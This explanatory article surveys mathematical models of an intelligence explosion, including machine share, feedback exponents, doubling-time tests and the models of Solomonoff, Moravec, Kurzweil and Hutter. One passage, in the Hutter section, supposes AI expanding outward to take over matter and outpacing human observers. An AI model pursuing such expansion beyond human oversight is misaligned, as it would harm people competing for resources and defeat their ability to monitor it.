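# How machine intelligence would grow once machines do most of the thinking: power-law and sudden-takeoff models

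## Machine share, doubling time and the shapes of growth

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence (AI) improves very fast because AI systems do the work of improving AI. The British mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965. He argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also design better machines than people can, leaving human intelligence far behind. Computer scientists, economists and philosophers have since turned the argument into equations. Their models all assume that machines supply a growing part of the computation or research that goes into better machines, but they differ in the growth that results. In some, progress keeps a steady exponential pace. In others, each doubling of capability takes longer than the last, and in several, the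 equations reach infinity on a particular date.

### The feedback loop and the machine share

In the classic version of the loop, which the research group Forethought describes in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, AI systems improve algorithms, training data and other software, which leads to more capable AI systems that improve the software further. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), adds loops in which AI improves hardware, for example by designing better chips. He also gives examples of machines already doing a little of the work. AI has found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, the basic operation of a neural network, and it helps write the code of new AI systems.

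How far the loop has closed depends on how much of the work machines do. Suppose people supply a constant effort H and machines supply an effort M. The machine share is M/(H + M), and the crossover is when it reaches one half, so that M equals H. If M keeps doubling while H stays constant, the share climbs from 10 to 90 per cent in a little over six doublings. Total effort grows smoothly through the crossover, where it is twice what people supply alone. But only M depends on how good the machines are, so their quality matters more to the total as it shifts from mostly H well before the crossover to mostly M well after it.

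The machine share is meaningful only when we specify what it is a share of. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from the AI company OpenAI, whose coding agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday by mid-August 2026. Measured by running time, the machine share was therefore about three quarters. Li and colleagues warn that running time is not an estimate of effective research labour, and OpenAI itself noted that human steering still mattered. The machine share of research progress could be far lower than three quarters at the same time.

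### One equation and its solutions

Most of the models reduce, at least in their final phase, to one equation:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is machine capability, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The feedback exponent p (Ord writes r) determines how strongly capability affects its own growth. Doubling A multiplies the rate of improvement by 2^p, which is about 1.4 if p is 1/2, 2 if p is 1, and 4 if p is 2. Economists derive p by weighing the growing supply of machine researchers against the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. As Ord points out, the simplest derivation assumes that AI does all the labour, so the equation applies to the period when the machine share is close to one.

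To solve it, divide both sides by A^p and integrate from the starting level A₀. For any p other than 1 this gives

A^(1−p) = A₀^(1−p) + (1 − p)kt

When p is below 1, the right-hand side rises in a straight line for ever, and A grows roughly as t^(1/(1−p)). That is power-law growth: t^2 for p = 1/2, t^4 for p = 3/4, a plain straight line for p = 0. When p is above 1, the factor (1 − p) is negative, so the right-hand side falls in a straight line and hits zero at

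t* = 1/((p − 1)kA₀^(p−1))

and since A is now raised to a negative power on the left, A becomes infinite there. This is hyperbolic growth, and t* is its finite-time singularity. Between the two sits p = 1, where the integral is a logarithm and the solution is the ordinary exponential A₀e^(kt).

If k = 1 and A = 1 at the start, the solution for p = 1/2 is (1 + t/2)^2, which reaches 36 at t = 10. For p = 1 it is e^t, which reaches about 22,000 at t = 10. For p = 2 it is 1/(1 − t), which goes to infinity at t = 1, so there is no value at t = 10 to compare.

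Those exponents lie far apart. Closer to 1 the curves start out nearly identical. With the same k and the same start, exponents of 0.9, 1 and 1.1 give 2.59, 2.72 and 2.87 at t = 1, a spread that any real measure of AI progress would swamp with noise. At t = 9.9 they give about 970, about 20,000 and 10^20. An error of a tenth in p hardly matters for next year's forecast and settles everything about the long run. (Equations outside this power form can also produce growth between the exponential and the singular, such as double-exponential growth, which outruns any exponential yet stays finite at every date.)

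### The doubling-time test

The three regimes are easiest to tell apart by how long each doubling takes. In the worked example, growing from A to 2A takes 0.83 times the square root of A when p = 1/2, 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) whatever the value of A when p = 1, and 1/(2A) when p = 2.

| Climb in capability | p = 1/2 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 to 4 | 1.17 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
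| 4 to 8 | 1.66 | 0.69 | 0.125 |
| 8 to 16 | 2.34 | 0.69 | 0.0625 |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 26.2 | 0.69 | 0.0005 |

The singularity occurs because the doubling times in the last column (a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on) add up to 1, so infinitely many doublings fit into one unit of time.

Each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before, so if the equation holds, we can calculate p from the ratio of successive doubling times. A constant ratio above 1 means power-law growth, a ratio of 1 means exponential growth, and a constant ratio below 1 means growth will reach a singularity. In that last case, the length of the next doubling also gives the date of the singularity. In an example from Li and colleagues, p is 1.39 and the next doubling takes 4.5 months, which puts the singularity 19 months away.

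(A doubling time can also mean the time to double if today's pace held, which is 0.69 divided by the current growth rate. The two readings agree only for an exponential. With p = 1.39, a pace that would double capability in 4.5 months in fact doubles it in 3.94, because the pace picks up on the way.)

Doubling times can keep shrinking without leading to a singularity, as a simple example from Ord shows. Suppose some measure of AI grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. If the monthly growth rate keeps rising by 10 percentage points, the measure grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), which is faster than any exponential but finite at every date. Its first four doublings take about 3.7, 1.5, 1.2 and 1.0 months. Later doublings keep getting shorter, but by less each time, and their sum has no limit. A singularity under dA/dt = kA^p requires each doubling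 time to be the same fraction of the previous one, and a handful of noisy doublings will rarely show whether that is the case.

Even an observer with unrealistically good data may need many months to tell accelerating progress from steady progress. Li and colleagues model progress as separate improvements that arrive at random moments, each multiplying capability by the same factor. They ask how many improvements an observer must see to distinguish the two kinds of progress with at most a 5 per cent chance of mistaking either for the other. The observer sees every improvement and knows in advance the starting rate and how strong the acceleration would be. With p = 1.39, a starting pace of one doubling per 4.5 months and improvements of 1 per cent each, the decision takes 130 improvements, or about 6.6 months, and some 10 months then remain on average before capability becomes infinite in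 the model. If each improvement doubles capability, nine are enough, but they take about 17 months and leave less than two. Li and colleagues present these numbers as illustrations, and nobody knows how large a typical improvement in AI is. A real observer would see less and need longer.

A further difficulty is that data from before machines take over can show ordinary exponential growth even if a singularity follows. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, supposes that people of fixed intelligence I do all the engineering until AI reaches their level. Until then, the AI's intelligence A grows exponentially, following dA/dt = kIA. AI then replaces the engineers, so A replaces I and the equation becomes dA/dt = kA^2. Kendiukhov's example starts with humans 100 times ahead and machine performance doubling every 18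 months. Machines reach parity after about 10 years, and the singularity follows a little over 2 years later.

The jump from no machine share to a full one in a single moment is crude, and Kendiukhov grants that hyperbolic growth could begin earlier, for instance if AI became good at AI engineering before it matched people in general. But the model exposes a real problem in estimating the exponent p. While people do the work, the data determine only the product kI, and the same smooth exponential is compatible with any value of p afterwards. Evidence about p has to come from the period when machines already do enough of the work to change the shape of the growth curve.

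### Three meanings of "power law"

Power-law growth here means growth as a fixed power of elapsed time, such as t^2 or t^4. The equation dA/dt = kA^p produces it when p is below 1. However high the power, it is slower than exponential growth in the long run.

Physicists and some forecasters also fit "power laws" in the time remaining before a critical date T. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg describes how Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted curves of the form (T − t)^β to world population, economic output and financial data. With a negative β, such a curve is hyperbolic and corresponds to exponents p above 1. Its doublings get faster without limit, whereas those of the other kind of power law get slower.

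In machine learning, "power law" most often refers to a relation between capability and computing power. Under the field's "scaling laws", for example, a model's error falls as a power of the computing power used to train it. Such a relation does not include time, so on its own it implies no particular shape of growth. If capability rose as the square root of computing power, and computing power doubled every six months, capability would grow exponentially, doubling every year. If computing power grew only as t^2, the same square-root relation would make capability grow linearly.

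The three relations are confused partly because they all plot as straight lines when both axes are logarithmic. Only the horizontal axis shows whether a line is plotted against time elapsed, time remaining or computing power.

### What infinity in a model means

Almost nobody who proposes a hyperbolic model expects anything to become infinite. Sandberg lists nine meanings of "technological singularity" and notes that few if any people find one of them, infinite progress in finite time, plausible. Ord is not sure anyone in the field believes it. Kendiukhov distinguishes a weak singularity, in which machine intelligence passes human intelligence, from a strong one, in which it goes to infinity. A weak singularity can happen under exponential or even linear growth.

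The usual reading of t* is that the model must fail before then because something it leaves out takes over, perhaps a resource shortage or a physical limit. The model can still be useful until it fails, just as an exponential model of bacteria is useful until the dish fills up. In the example with p = 2, capability has grown a thousandfold by t = 0.999. If the model broke down at that moment, it would miss only the last thousandth of the time and would still be right about the thousandfold rise. The case for a hyperbola therefore depends on a good fit over some period and a mechanism that explains it.

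A good fit can also mislead. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population, and the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Each doubling on the curve takes half the time that remains. With 3 billion people alive in 1960 and 67 years to go, the population would have reached 6 billion around 1993, 12 billion around 2010 and 24 billion around 2018. When the date arrived, IBTimes UK reported in *End of the World Today?* (2026) that the curve gave more than 25 billion people by 2020, compared with a United Nations estimate of about 8.2 billion for 2024. The growth rate of world population had peaked in 1963, three years after the paper came out. The curve depended on more people making progress that supported still more people. This stopped working because families chose to have fewer children, and there was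 no sign of this in the two thousand years of earlier data.

### Capability without a unit

Unlike population, intelligence has no unit that researchers agree on, and Ord separates two problems. First, people who study AI don't agree on what intelligence is. It could be a wide range of skills, say, or the ability to learn new skills from little data. Second, even if they agreed and could rank all AI systems from least to most intelligent, they would still have no agreed way to put numbers on the ranking. In chess, for example, players' Elo ratings are logarithms of an underlying strength that gives the odds of winning. The same series of chess programs can therefore show linear progress in Elo (p = 0) and exponential progress in odds (p = 1).

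Modellers avoid this problem by measuring something countable. Kendiukhov uses processor performance, though he concedes that such measures only correlate with what people mean by intelligence. A tenfold error in the estimated human lead moves the date in his model by just under five years, but the uncertainty is much larger than tenfold. The estimates he cites for the brain's computing power run from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 operations per second, against 10^17 for the leading computers he considered. Depending on the estimate, machines had already passed the brain when he wrote or needed up to another 40 years.

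Recent economic models more often let A stand for computational efficiency, the amount of AI work that a given stock of chips can do. This is far easier to measure, and it directly affects the supply of machine researchers. Ord objects that such a model describes a "labour explosion", in which the number of researchers keeps growing but their ability stays the same. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

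## Solomonoff's 1985 model of a research community joined by machines

Ray Solomonoff, an American mathematician who had attended the 1956 Dartmouth workshop where AI got its name, supplied the equations and dates that Good's 1965 argument lacked in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). Hall (2013), in *Further Reflections on the Timescale of AI*, calls this arguably the first formal mathematical model of the technological singularity. In the model, the community of researchers who advance computer science grows as machines join it, at a rate set by spending on them.

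### The milestones and their price

Solomonoff divided the history of AI into milestones A to G, and his growth model concerns the last three. Milestone E is a machine with roughly human problem-solving ability in the fields its designers chose, presumably mathematics, science and industry. At Milestone F, machines have about the capacity of the whole computer science community, and at G they have many times that capacity. He thought that at most several thousand people were responsible for advances in computer science, and that ten thousand copies of a Milestone E machine would come close to matching them. The original would be expensive to train, but the copies would be cheap because one machine's memory can be transferred quickly to another. He expected the step from E to F to take not much more than ten years.

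Solomonoff based his dates for the hardware on its estimated cost. In 1985 he guessed that a machine with the computing power of a human brain would cost ten million dollars, so ten thousand of them would cost 100 billion. He assumed that the cost of computing would halve every four years, which would bring the total down to about 100 million dollars by 2025, and his equations start from that point.

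The software might not be ready by then. Solomonoff considered a general theory of problem solving (his Milestone B) the critical bottleneck. He thought it could take 1 to 50 years, with roughly another decade to reach Milestone E. *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (Özkural, 2013) proposed a way around this. Once computers matched the brain's energy efficiency, which Özkural projected for 2023 to 2026, sufficiently complete brain simulations could do the research even without a theory of intelligence.

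### Two equations become one

Let c be the size of the research community, people and machines together, in units of the human community. People stay at 1 throughout, so machines supply c − 1 and the machine share is (c − 1)/c. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, with x = 1 at the start. Solomonoff's first equation describes the purchase of machine researchers:

dc/dt = Rx

R is the steady rate of spending on machines. At R = 1, one year's spending would buy machines equal to the whole human community at the starting price. If those machines cost 100 million dollars at that price, spending 10 million dollars a year gives R = 0.1.

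The other equation describes how research makes computing cheaper:

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

If c stayed at 1, x should double every four years as before, so A is (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173. At c = 2, when machines match people, cost halves every two years instead of every four.

To combine them, write the second equation as dx/dt = Acx and divide it by the first, which gives dx/dc = Ac/R. Integrating from the start, where both c and x equal 1, gives x = 1 + A(c² − 1)/(2R). Putting this into the first equation leaves

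dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Once c is large, the c² term dominates and the feedback exponent p is 2. The square, which is in neither of the original equations, arises because a larger community makes the price of computing fall faster, and cheaper computing makes the community grow faster. For any positive R, however small, c becomes infinite at a finite date.

### When machines match people

Solomonoff gave the time to infinity for three rates of spending. The table compares his figures with those from direct integration and adds the crossover, at c = 2. All times are in years.

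| R | Crossover | Infinity (Solomonoff) | Infinity (integration) | Crossover to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 4.62 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 11.11 | 11.0 | 5.7 |
| 0.01 | 15.1 | 21.51 | 21.4 | 6.3 |

His figures are all about a tenth of a year too long. He did not explain how he got them, but a calculation in coarse time steps would give times that are too long, because it would lag behind an accelerating curve.

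Spending affects the time before the crossover much more than the time after it. Cutting spending a hundredfold delays the crossover by 14 years but adds less than three years to the time from the crossover to infinity. However small R is, that time can never exceed about 6.3 years, because a community that spends less reaches the crossover later, when computing is already very cheap.

With R = 0.1 and a start in 2025, machines would match people around 2030 (Milestone F), and the model would reach infinity around 2036. This is slower than Solomonoff once imagined. *Algorithmic Probability and Friends* (Dowe, 2013) quotes his feeling from the 1960s that the realization of artificial intelligence would be "a sudden occurrence".

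Solomonoff thought growth by a factor of at least 100 within those 11 years was very likely, though he did not believe in the infinity. He identified this growth with Milestone G. In the equation, c reaches 100 only six weeks before the singularity. He pictured the result as a century of inventions, from relativity and the aeroplane to lasers and large computers, arriving in a single year.

### Faster researchers instead of more of them

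A simpler story often goes under Solomonoff's name. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, calls it "Solomonoff's law" and takes the wording from a 1996 text by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Computing speed doubles every two years while people do the research. Now let AI systems of human ability do it, running on the computers they design. After two years their speed doubles, so the next two years of their work take one calendar year, the next two take six months, and so on. The intervals 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... add up to four years. (If the researchers speed up continuously, instead of waiting for each doubling to finish, infinity comes after about 2.9 years.)

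In the speed story, the number of researchers is fixed, and all of them move to the newest chips at once without anyone buying machines. Machines do all the work from the first day, so there is no crossover. In Solomonoff's model, people keep working at their old speed, and a machine bought in year one is no faster in year five. His equations make computing per dollar, x, grow roughly as the square of c, so the feedback exponent p for x is only 3/2. Late in the process, each doubling of x takes about 71 per cent as long as the one before. In the speed story, p is 2 for computing speed, and each doubling takes 50 per cent as long as the one before. The doubling times have a finite sum in both cases.

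In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote the speedup as an equation. If y is the total time the researchers have experienced, and computing speed is e^y, then dy/dt = e^y, and y reaches infinity at a finite date. He used this model to examine a stall in chip progress that would have lasted ten years in the ordinary world. Researchers running 64 times faster than people would still need ten years of their own time to get through it, but less than two months would pass outside.

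Yudkowsky called the scenario unrealistic. He noted that cheaper computing would also pay for more researchers, and that somebody would soon try to make the researchers smarter as well as faster. The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments that the model omits what even the simplest growth models include. Yudkowsky also insisted that researchers who run on computers are very different from researchers who use them. He guessed that giving engineers at the chip maker Intel computers ten years older or newer would change their 18-month doubling time by about a month. A commenter replied that engineers could not design modern chips on such old machines, but neither of them had figures from Intel. By then the roboticist Hans Moravec had written equations in which computing power adds to research directly, without the budget in Solomonoff's model.

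### Physical limits and the view from outside

Hutter, a theorist of AI at the Australian National University, found the halving argument the most compelling case for a singularity, though he expected physics to rule out a literal infinity. Computers could improve only until they became "computronium", the best possible computer per unit of matter. He thought today's machines were so far from that limit that a planet made of computronium would still be a reasonable approximation to a singularity.

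He distinguishes two directions of growth. In an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter becomes ever more efficient computers until it is computronium, matter that computes as efficiently as physically possible. In an outward explosion, computers of fixed efficiency take over more and more matter. In principle, only the speed of light limits how fast they spread, and people would compete for resources with something they could not outrun.

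People watching an inward explosion could at first record what the fast minds did and play it back in slow motion, but they would fall further and further behind. Eventually their recording equipment would no longer keep up, and they would have only coarse statistics, such as heat output. Even a perfect record might not help, because an efficient society would compress its information, and maximally compressed information looks exactly like random noise. Hutter doubts that the watchers would connect what they saw with intelligence.

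The inhabitants might not notice the speedup either, because if their whole simulated world sped up together, their thoughts would keep pace with their surroundings. They would only see the outside world slow down. Hutter concludes that a speed explosion is not necessarily an intelligence explosion.

Hutter also considers using the extra computing power to run more minds instead of faster ones, which is much closer to Solomonoff's model. Each mind then has a fixed amount of computing power, so its intelligence stays bounded even if its algorithms improve. The society could still produce more inventions per year, but Hutter sees no clear sign that adding individuals makes its decisions more intelligent. Solomonoff's equations require only more inventions, provided that these make computing cheaper.

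Hutter's last complication is that intelligence may have an upper limit. Chess, for example, has a perfect strategy, which a program can approach but not surpass. If perfect play scores 1 and the program's score I rises steadily towards it, there is no explosion on that scale, but the same progress measured as 1/(1 − I) reaches infinity when I reaches 1. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible. He leaves open how far people are from the limit in the real world, which is much richer than chess.

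### Does more research mean faster progress?

The weakest part of Solomonoff's model is the assumption that the cost of computing falls at a rate proportional to the number of researchers. Yudkowsky remarks that ten thousand researchers cannot do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years. Suppose, then, that the rate rises only as the square root of c, or does not respond to c at all. With everything else unchanged and R = 0.1, the model gives these times in years:

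| How the rate of cost decline depends on c | Crossover | c = 100 | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 5.3 | 10.9 | 11.0 |
| As the square root | 5.6 | 16.2 | 17.9 |
| Not at all | 5.8 | 29.7 | Never |

The crossover barely moves because its timing depends almost entirely on the money spent and the old trend in prices. An observer who saw machines match people on schedule would therefore have learned almost nothing about what came next. Crowding among researchers alone does not remove the singularity. In the square-root case it lowers p from 2 to 1.5, and any positive dependence on c keeps p above 1.

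A stronger reason to doubt the singularity is that each halving of cost may need more research than the last. Later economic models address these diminishing returns directly. Solomonoff's own account of the past contains a hint of them. He describes the fall in computing costs as a steady exponential, even though computer science grew from almost nothing after the Second World War. If the pace had been proportional to the number of researchers, costs should have fallen faster and faster as the field grew. Yudkowsky notes that past data fit equally well whether chip progress depends on calendar time or on time spent doing research, so they cannot test his equation any better than Kendiukhov's.

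The pace the equations predict near the end is also hard to believe. At c = 100, the cost of computing would halve every two weeks. The second equation's only input is research, so it leaves out the time needed to build a chip factory or test its chips.

Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down as the date approaches, and he named the continued fall in computing costs as the critical part of the model. He wrote that costs had continued to fall only because radically new technologies kept arriving, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He could foresee enough new technology for "several more orders of magnitude" but admitted that expecting more rested only on faith based on past performance. His model depends heavily on this faith, because costs must fall a thousandfold to reach the starting point in 2025 and about another 8,700-fold to reach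 c = 100 with R = 0.1, almost seven orders of magnitude in all.

Solomonoff added two afterthoughts to the paper. The first was that the hardware for a human-level machine might cost 3 to 10 times more than he had assumed, which would delay the start by about 6 to 13 years if costs halved every four years. The second was that he suspected he had overestimated the size of the machine needed to match the whole research community, by at least the same factor and probably much more. Scientists share ideas through speech, which is slow, while each part of a large machine would have rapid access to everything in the other parts. He therefore expected a machine with n times the capacity to be far more than n times as productive. If he was right, research speeds up more than in proportion to computing power, not less, as the square-root case assumes. He offered no measurements to support this, and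 no machine researchers existed in 1985 to measure.

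## Moravec's equations for computers overtaking human researchers

In Solomonoff's model, machines join research only as fast as people buy them. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) leaves out the budget and lets the world's computers add to research directly. The title refers to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer who restated Good's argument in a 1993 essay. Sandberg notes that the essay contains no quantitative model.

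In Moravec's model, W is the world's knowledge and V is the speed and memory of its computers. He chose units that make all the constants disappear. He first assumed that each equal step in knowledge multiplies computing power by the same factor, so V = exp(W).

### From people alone to computers alone

Suppose a constant number of people work at a steady pace without help from computers. Knowledge, W, then grows at a constant rate, dW/dt = 1, which gives W = t. Computing power is V = e^t, which doubles every ln 2, or about 0.69, units of time. This is the long exponential rise known as Moore's law.

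If computers do all the research instead, and doubling computing power doubles the rate at which they produce knowledge, then dW/dt = V. Computing power then follows dV/dt = V^2, so the feedback exponent p is 2, as in Yudkowsky's later model of accelerated researchers. If the singularity occurs at t = 0, the solution is V = −1/t for t < 0. Moravec remarked that people might mistake this curve for an exponential around t = −1, and its growth rate at t = −1 is the same as under the old Moore's law.

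He thought it most realistic that people would carry on at their steady pace while computers gradually overtook them:

dW/dt = 1 + V

People contribute the 1 and computers the V. The machine share of new knowledge is therefore V/(1 + V), and the crossover comes when V = 1. To solve the equation, let u = 1/V, which equals exp(−W). Then du/dt = −u(1 + 1/u) = −(u + 1), so u + 1 shrinks exponentially. If t again counts from the singularity, where u = 0, then u + 1 = e^(−t), and

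V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1)

Substituting this into the formula for the machine share gives e^t. The share doubles every old doubling time until it reaches 1 at the singularity. The crossover happens at t = −ln 2, exactly one old doubling time before the singularity.

| Old doubling times left | Machine share | Pace of research (people alone = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | 1.14 |
| 2 | 25% | 1.33 |
| 1 | 50% | 2 |
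| 0.5 | 71% | 3.4 |
| 0.1 | 93% | 15 |
| 0.01 | 99.3% | 145 |

If computing power originally doubled every two years, research would be only a third faster than usual four years before the singularity. The interval between crossover and singularity does not depend on how good computers are at research. If they contributed a tenth as much as assumed, both events would happen about 3.3 doubling times later, still one doubling time apart. In Solomonoff's model, the interval can stretch to about 1.6 of the original doubling times because the model accounts for the cost of the machines.

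### A weaker link from knowledge to computing power

Moravec called the assumption V = exp(W) "surely too optimistic". He had been thinking of independent innovations that multiply each other's effects, such as a faster sorting algorithm, a chip design that gets more computation from the same number of gates, and a circuit technology that fits more gates into the same space. But new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete or dilutes its effect, and searching a growing store of knowledge may take more computation.

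He therefore tried weaker relations and found the singularity hard to remove. It remains if V is exp(√W), or even exp(W^(1/4)). It also remains if V = W^2, which he justified by supposing that the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge. The equation is then dW/dt = 1 + W^2, much like Solomonoff's equation for the research community. Its solution is W = tan t, which becomes infinite at t = π/2. Growth slowed to an exponential, W = e^t − 1, only when he weakened the relation to V = W.

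Moravec stopped there, though his doubts about exp(W) leave room for relations weaker still. Suppose V = √W, so that doubling computing power takes four times the knowledge. Then dW/dt = 1 + √W, and integrating from W = 0 at t = 0 gives

t = 2√W − 2 ln(1 + √W)

Once W is large, the logarithm is small compared with √W, so W grows roughly as t^2/4. Computing power grows roughly linearly, as t/2.

The table compares the three relations, each starting from no knowledge. One unit of time is how long people alone would take to reach W = 1, the point where computers match them.

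| Relation | Crossover | Machine share 90% | Machine share 99% | Growth of W in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V = √W | 0.61 | 13.4 | 189 | Power law, about t^2/4 |
| V = W | 0.69 | 2.3 | 4.6 | Exponential |
| V = W^2 | 0.79 | 1.25 | 1.47 | Infinite at 1.57 |

The machine share approaches one in every row as computers take over research completely. Growth in knowledge then becomes a power law, an exponential or a singularity, depending on how much computing power a given increase in knowledge brings. At the crossover, research runs at twice the human pace in all three cases, but the pace is rising twice as fast for V = W as for V = √W, and twice as fast again for V = W^2.

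The history of computing does not settle which relation is right, because the number of researchers changed over time. If it had been constant, knowledge (W) would have grown linearly, and computing power (V) would have grown linearly under V = W and quadratically under V = W^2. Computing power actually grew exponentially, which under the same assumption would favour V = exp(W), the relation Moravec considered too optimistic. But if research effort grew exponentially, so did knowledge and every power of it, including the square root. Moore's law is then compatible with every row of the table.

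Moravec varied how knowledge raises computing power, but he always assumed that research rises in proportion to computing power. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) measured how much extra computing power had improved results in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. They found that linear improvements took exponentially more computing power. Ten times the computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points in chess and 246 in Go, and it improved three-day weather forecasts by a third of a degree. If research behaved the same way, its pace would rise only with the logarithm of V, and the equation would become dW/dt = 1 + ln V. Even with V = exp(W), this gives dW/dt = 1 + W, so knowledge would grow exponentially and no longer reach a singularity.

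The chess result, however, depends on the scale, because Elo is logarithmic. A gain of 242 points from a tenfold increase in computing power multiplies the odds of winning by about four, so the odds rise as roughly the 0.6th power of computing power. If that power replaces the logarithm, V = exp(W) again gives a singularity. Forecast error is measured in degrees, an ordinary scale, so the weather result can't be changed in this way. But neither forecast accuracy nor chess strength measures how fast a field makes discoveries.

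### The narrow zone between exponential and singular growth

In 1999 Moravec could not analytically solve the cases between V = W and V = W^2. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), he dropped the human contribution, which left dx/dt = x^p, and wrote exponents slightly above 1 as (n + 1)/n. Starting from x = 1, the singularity occurs at t = n, so an exponent of 1.1 puts it at t = 10 and an exponent of 1.01 at t = 100. If progress starts at one doubling every two years, those dates are about 29 and 289 years away. The singularity comes later as the exponent falls towards 1, but it disappears only when the exponent reaches 1.

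Moravec then looked for growth that is faster than exponential yet stays finite, and found it by multiplying x by a logarithm:

dx/dt = x(1 + ln x)

Substituting y = ln x turns this into dy/dt = 1 + y, so y grows exponentially and x = exp(e^t − 1), which is double-exponential growth. Squaring the logarithm brings the singularity back, because the equation for y becomes dy/dt = 1 + y^2, the tangent equation from 1999. Raising the whole factor (1 + ln x) to any power above 1 also brings it back. The same boundary between exponential and singular growth that applied to x now applies to ln x.

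The same pattern appears at every further level. A factor containing the logarithm of the logarithm gives a triple exponential, which stays finite at every date, but raising that factor to a power above 1 gives a singularity. Adding another logarithm gives a quadruple exponential. Moravec wondered about the limit of this endless product, which he thought would be barely faster than linear but only infinitesimally short of producing a singularity.

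A singular equation in this zone can stay well behind a non-singular one for almost its entire course. At t = 3, the double exponential has multiplied x by about 190 million, while the equation with exponent 1.1 has multiplied it by 35. The singular curve overtakes only just before t = 10. A sudden takeoff is therefore possible even without a mathematical singularity.

### Kurzweil's case for a double exponential

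The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil argued for growth inside this zone in an exchange with Moravec and Vinge, the "Singularity Math Trialogue". In the passage that Sandberg quotes, Kurzweil found it hard to justify theoretically a rate of knowledge growth proportional to knowledge raised to a power above 1, but he thought he could justify an extra logarithmic factor by analogy with networks. If the number of internet users doubles, the internet's value to each user rises much less than twofold. Kurzweil took the value to each user to be proportional to log n, where n is the number of users, which makes the value of the whole network proportional to n log n. Robert Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, had proposed n^2 for the whole network.

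Kurzweil put the argument into an equation in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. With knowledge in place of users, it becomes dW/dt = W + W ln W. This is Moravec's logarithmic equation, and it has the same double-exponential solution. (Kurzweil printed the solution as exp(e^t), without the −1.)

Odlyzko and Tilly (2005) had independent reasons to doubt Metcalfe's rule. They objected that it treats all connections as equally valuable, and offered several quantitative arguments that a network's value grows as n log n instead. The Kurzweil Library's *Researchers* (2005) gives an example from their work in which merging two networks of 1,048,576 members each would add only 5 per cent to their value, compared with 100 per cent under Metcalfe's rule.

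Later data fit steeper curves better. Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Facebook and Tencent Data Fit a Cube Law Better than Metcalfe's Law*, compared each company's annual revenue with its number of monthly users. For Facebook from 2004 to 2020, the typical error was 14 per cent of the range of revenues with n log n, 6 per cent with n^2 and under 3 per cent with n^3. For Tencent, n log n also fitted worse than n^2 or n^3. But revenue is a doubtful measure of value, since a company can learn to earn more from each user without any network effect. Tencent's revenue rose in 2019 while its user count fell.

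The larger gap in Kurzweil's argument is that a formula for a network's value at its current size does not give the rate at which knowledge grows. If it did, the revenue data would point to dW/dt = W^3, and hence to a singularity.

Kurzweil's appendix also reaches a double exponential without networks. He assumes V = c₁W, which he considers conservative for the same reason that Moravec began with exp(W): innovations tend to multiply one another's effects. Knowledge then grows in proportion to computing power, dW/dt = c₂V, and the result is an ordinary exponential. These equations have no human contribution, so the machine share is one from the start and there is no crossover. He then adds the resources that society devotes to computing, N, which grow exponentially on their own:

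N = c₃e^(c₄t)

dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W

The growth rate of W now rises exponentially. If W₀ is the starting level, the solution is

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)(e^(c₄t) − 1)]

For evidence, Kurzweil relied on the price of computing. He reported that computing power per dollar had doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year towards the end. Kurzweil's essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, from 2001, gives a fitted curve for the calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

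10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The doubling time on this curve is 4.1 years in 1900, 2.2 in 1950 and 1.2 in 2000. Moravec also derived his dates for machines overtaking brains from it.

Moravec's rounded doubling times fit a hyperbola, which ends in a singularity, at least as well as a double exponential. On a hyperbola, the doubling time at the current pace falls in a straight line to zero. If we assign his doubling times of three, two and one years to 1900, 1950 and 2000, they lie on a line that reaches zero in 2050, with a feedback exponent of about 1.03. Three rounded numbers are not enough to tell the two curves apart.

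Kurzweil's other reason for preferring the double exponential was that he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine, since matter and energy are apparently finite. But finite resources must eventually stop exponential growth too, whether plain or double. His fitted curve reaches 10^58 calculations per second for $1,000 in 2100, about 10^32 times his estimate for all human brains combined.

### Why would resources grow on their own?

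Sandberg questioned the equation for N. He did not see why computing resources should grow exponentially at a steady, independent rate if growing knowledge also benefits the economy and population that provide them. He argued that with any positive feedback from knowledge to resources, the equations would behave essentially like those with an exponent above 1 and reach a singularity. For instance, if N grows as the tenth root of W, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to W^1.1.

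The objection holds for every power of W, however small, but "any" is slightly too strong. If N depended on knowledge only through 1 + ln W, the result would be Moravec's logarithmic equation, and growth would stay finite at every date.

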